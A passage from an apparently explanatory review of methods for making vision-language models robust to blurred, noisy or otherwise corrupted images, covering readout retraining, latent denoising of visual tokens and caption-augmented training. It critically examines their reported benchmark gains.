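1. The vision encoder DINOv3 turns the picture into 576 vectors.
2. An optional recovery module adjusts the vectors of a damaged picture, aiming to make them resemble those of the clean one.
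3. A readout, which is a small network of about 20 million parameters, converts the vectors into the visual tokens that the language model expects.
4. The language model answers. Its weights never change.

They first trained the readout on clean pictures. In some versions, they trained it further on a mixture of clean and damaged ones. This gives four combinations, with or without the recovery module and with or without the extra readout training.

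With LLaVA-1.5 as the language model, the system scored 58.99% on GQA with neither change, 58.82% with recovery alone, 59.74% with extra readout training alone and 59.67% with both. The results were similar across the 36 combinations of four language models and nine benchmarks. Extra readout training alone raised the score in 34 of them, recovery alone raised it in only six, and adding recovery to the extra training raised it further in ten.

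The GQA scores by severity are harder to interpret. The next table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in percent.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3, extra readout training | Level 3, recovery and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 59.3 | 59.8 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.3 | 60.9 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| JPEG compression | 57.6 | 58.6 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
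| Overexposure | 56.8 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Underexposure | 59.6 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 60.3 |
| Average | 58.5 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 59.2 |

Only blur clearly lowers accuracy. Accuracy on overexposed images is 3.7 points higher at level 3 than at level 1, but the extra overexposure is unlikely to be the cause. The spacing of the scores suggests that each corruption has about 1,000 questions at each of levels 1 and 2 and about 2,000 at level 3, so the levels probably use different questions. If so, the difference between levels 1 and 3 has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Comparisons between systems at the same level are more precise because every system answers the same questions.

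The damage is also too mild to show much about robustness. The overall score gives equal weight to clean, moderately damaged and heavily damaged pictures, so the original system's clean score works out to about 59%. Even the strongest damage therefore lowers its score by only about a point on average. Extra readout training adds about 0.8 points both on clean pictures and at level 3, so it looks like a general improvement.

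A control experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this reading. Starting from the system with recovery, extra training on clean pictures alone raised the GQA score by 0.53 points, while extra training that included damaged pictures raised it by 0.85. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on damaged pictures. One likely reason is that the original training stopped early. It was limited to 750 steps of 64 examples, so it used at most 48,000 of the 72,140 examples available.

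The experiment is an even weaker test of recovery. On a sample of GQA pictures, the main recovery module made the damaged vectors less like the clean ones, lowering their average similarity from 0.988 to 0.894, so the drop in accuracy is unsurprising. A second module, trained on a general collection of photographs, moved the vectors closer to the clean ones, but on ImageNet it removed only about 3% of the error. The damage had changed the vectors so little that there was not much to restore. A module that removed most of the error under strong blur or warping might still help.

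The gain from extra readout training without recovery is larger than sampling error, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.96 points on GQA. But that interval covers only one training run. Across three random seeds, the gains were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.75 points, and the main results use the seed with the largest gain. The training data included all five corruption types, though not at the strongest level. The extra training takes very little compute because it runs for only 750 steps on a small network.

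With the replacement encoder and readout, LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 10% of TextVQA questions correctly, so the results may not apply to a model with its original parts.

### Reconstructing damaged tokens

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* describes a method that asks the language model itself to deal with the damage. No damaged pictures are necessary, because the training procedure damages the visual tokens directly:

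1. The encoder and projector turn a clean picture into visual tokens as usual.
2. The training software adds noise to about 10% of the tokens and replaces another 2% with a blank token. In a LLaVA with 576 visual tokens, that is 57 noisy and 11 blank ones.
3. The language model processes the damaged sequence together with the question.
4. Halfway through its layers, a small decoder tries to reconstruct the encoder's clean vectors at the damaged positions.
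5. Training reduces the errors in both the reconstruction and the answer.

For a token $z_i$, the noisy version is

$$\tilde z_i = (1-\tau_i)z_i + \tau_i\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\tau_i$ is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. The parts of the picture that matter most to the encoder mostly get noise, and less important parts mostly get blanks. LLaVA's language model processes tokens in order, so it can't use later parts of the picture to fill in a blank, and losing an important token completely would make the task too hard.

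The reconstruction has to match each clean vector and preserve how similar the patches are to one another. Each reconstructed vector must also be closer to its own target than to the other targets. After training, developers remove the decoder and stop damaging tokens, so answering a question takes no more computation than before. Training takes more, though the extra decoder is small.

The researchers trained three models and tested them on pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at ImageNet-C's levels 3 and 5. These are the gains over the same models without latent denoising, in points, averaged over ten benchmarks and the four groups of damage:

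| Model | Clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with a CLIP encoder | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA with a SigLIP encoder | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Latent denoising's lead is largest at level 5 for all three models, although it dips at level 3 for the LLaVA model with SigLIP. Latent denoising scored higher in all 264 comparisons on damaged pictures, including those on an eleventh benchmark, MME, which has a different scale. Scores on clean pictures rose on most of 18 benchmarks. The exceptions were small drops on MME for two models and on ScienceQA for one.

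Latent denoising still prevents little of the damage. Under the strongest blur, Qwen2.5-VL lost an average of 26.7 points without it and 25.8 with it, so most of the method's advantage at that level of blur was already present on clean pictures. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, strong blur reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 19.9% without the method and from 84.2% to 22.3% with it.

The 264 wins are also not fully independent, because they come from three pairs of trained models answering the same questions. The tables have no error bars, and one training run that happened to go well could produce wins on every benchmark. That probably didn't happen for all three models, but repeating the training runs would show how much of each gain is luck.

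It is also unclear whether the Qwen baseline received as much training as the version with latent denoising. The researchers call all their baselines matched, but in the training details they report the extra pass over 665,000 examples only for the denoising version. If the Qwen baseline skipped that pass, part of the gain comes from ordinary training.

The method seems sensitive to its design. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, the researchers chose the damaged tokens at random, regardless of how much they mattered to the encoder. On clean images, 13 of 17 scores were lower than without any denoising. Using only the basic reconstruction error lowered accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, from 55.6% to 50.2%. The method will probably need tuning for each new model, preferably on different benchmarks from those used for the final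 scores.

### Putting the picture into words

A model might also cope better if the text repeated some of what the picture shows. Ryan and colleagues express this idea by dividing the information that an image $V$ and a text $T$ provide about an answer $Y$:

$$I(V,T;Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S.$$

$R$ is information found in both the image and the text, $U_V$ is information found only in the image, $U_T$ is information found only in the text, and $S$ is information that appears only when the two are combined. Training questions usually keep the important information in the image to make models look at it. Adding a caption to the question should turn some of $U_V$ into $R$, and the model can then learn to use either source.

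On a dataset of hateful memes, captions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly doubled the estimated $R$ on validation examples, from 0.044 to 0.093. But the estimates are crude. On the same examples, captions from the small SmolVLM-2B raised $R$ by 40%, and random letters raised it by 42%.

For their general models, Ryan and colleagues used the larger Qwen model to caption a quarter or half of about 984,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned SmolVLM and LLaVA-OneVision models and tested them without captions on GQA. They reported losses relative to each model's clean score, so the losses don't show whether that score changed. The table converts the results to accuracy in percent. It lists the baseline first, then the model trained with captions on half the examples.

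| Model | Clean | Strongest image noise | Strongest text damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 29.8 / 31.1 | 26.8 / 28.9 | 9.1 / 11.4 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 31.7 / 28.9 | 28.2 / 25.7 | 13.6 / 15.1 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 39.7 / 39.7 | 35.8 / 36.9 | 17.9 / 17.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-4B | 33.3 / 35.8 | 33.1 / 35.4 | 8.5 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 37.2 / 38.3 | 35.2 / 36.3 | 8.2 / 8.3 |

Captions raised accuracy under the strongest noise by 1 to 2 points in four of the five models and lowered it by 2.5 points in the fifth. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by similar amounts in most cases, so only SmolVLM-256M and SmolVLM-2B show much extra benefit under noise. Captions raised accuracy under the strongest text damage by at most 2.3 points.

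The 4-billion-parameter model with captions on a quarter of the examples shows why clean accuracy matters. Its score rose by 9.2% under the strongest noise, making it the most robust model in the study by relative change. But its clean accuracy had fallen from 33.3% to 28.6%, and its score under that noise was only about 31%, below the baseline's 33% on the same noisy pictures.

Scores on other benchmarks changed even more. The 8-billion-parameter model's TextVQA score fell from 43.0% to 27.2% with captions on a quarter of the examples, but was 42.6% with captions on half. SmolVLM-256M's score fell from 38.4% to 25.3% with captions on half. Changes this large suggest that the training was unstable or that some models stopped giving answers in the expected form.

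Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours of computing on H100 processors, and adding captions barely changed that time. Writing up to 492,000 captions with a much larger model takes additional computing. The smaller model may also learn from the larger one's descriptions, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to shared information. Adding equally long text from the same Qwen model that doesn't describe the picture would help separate the two effects.

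### Which methods pass?

| Method | New corruptions? | Clean accuracy kept? | Gain where models fail? | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-trained encoder (AdvXLCLIP-L) | Yes, training added only attacks | No, nearly 3 points lower on questions | Large under attack | Yes, under attack |
| Extra readout training | Only a new level of familiar types | Yes, on GQA | Unclear, since the damage was mild | Yes on GQA, but it varies by seed |
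| Latent denoising | Yes | Mostly | Yes, 2 to 3 points | Probably, but without error bars |
| Captions on half the examples | Yes | Depends on model and benchmark | Under noise, in four of five models | Unclear |

Warping would test the last three methods harder, since every model family in VLM-RobustBench handled it badly. Ryan and colleagues damaged pictures only with noise, and Zhu and colleagues used blur, noise, compression and changes in exposure. The digital damage in the latent denoising tests probably includes warping, since the tests follow ImageNet-C, but the published scores average it with milder types of damage. A method could therefore do well in all of these tests and still not help with one of the corruptions that harm current models most.
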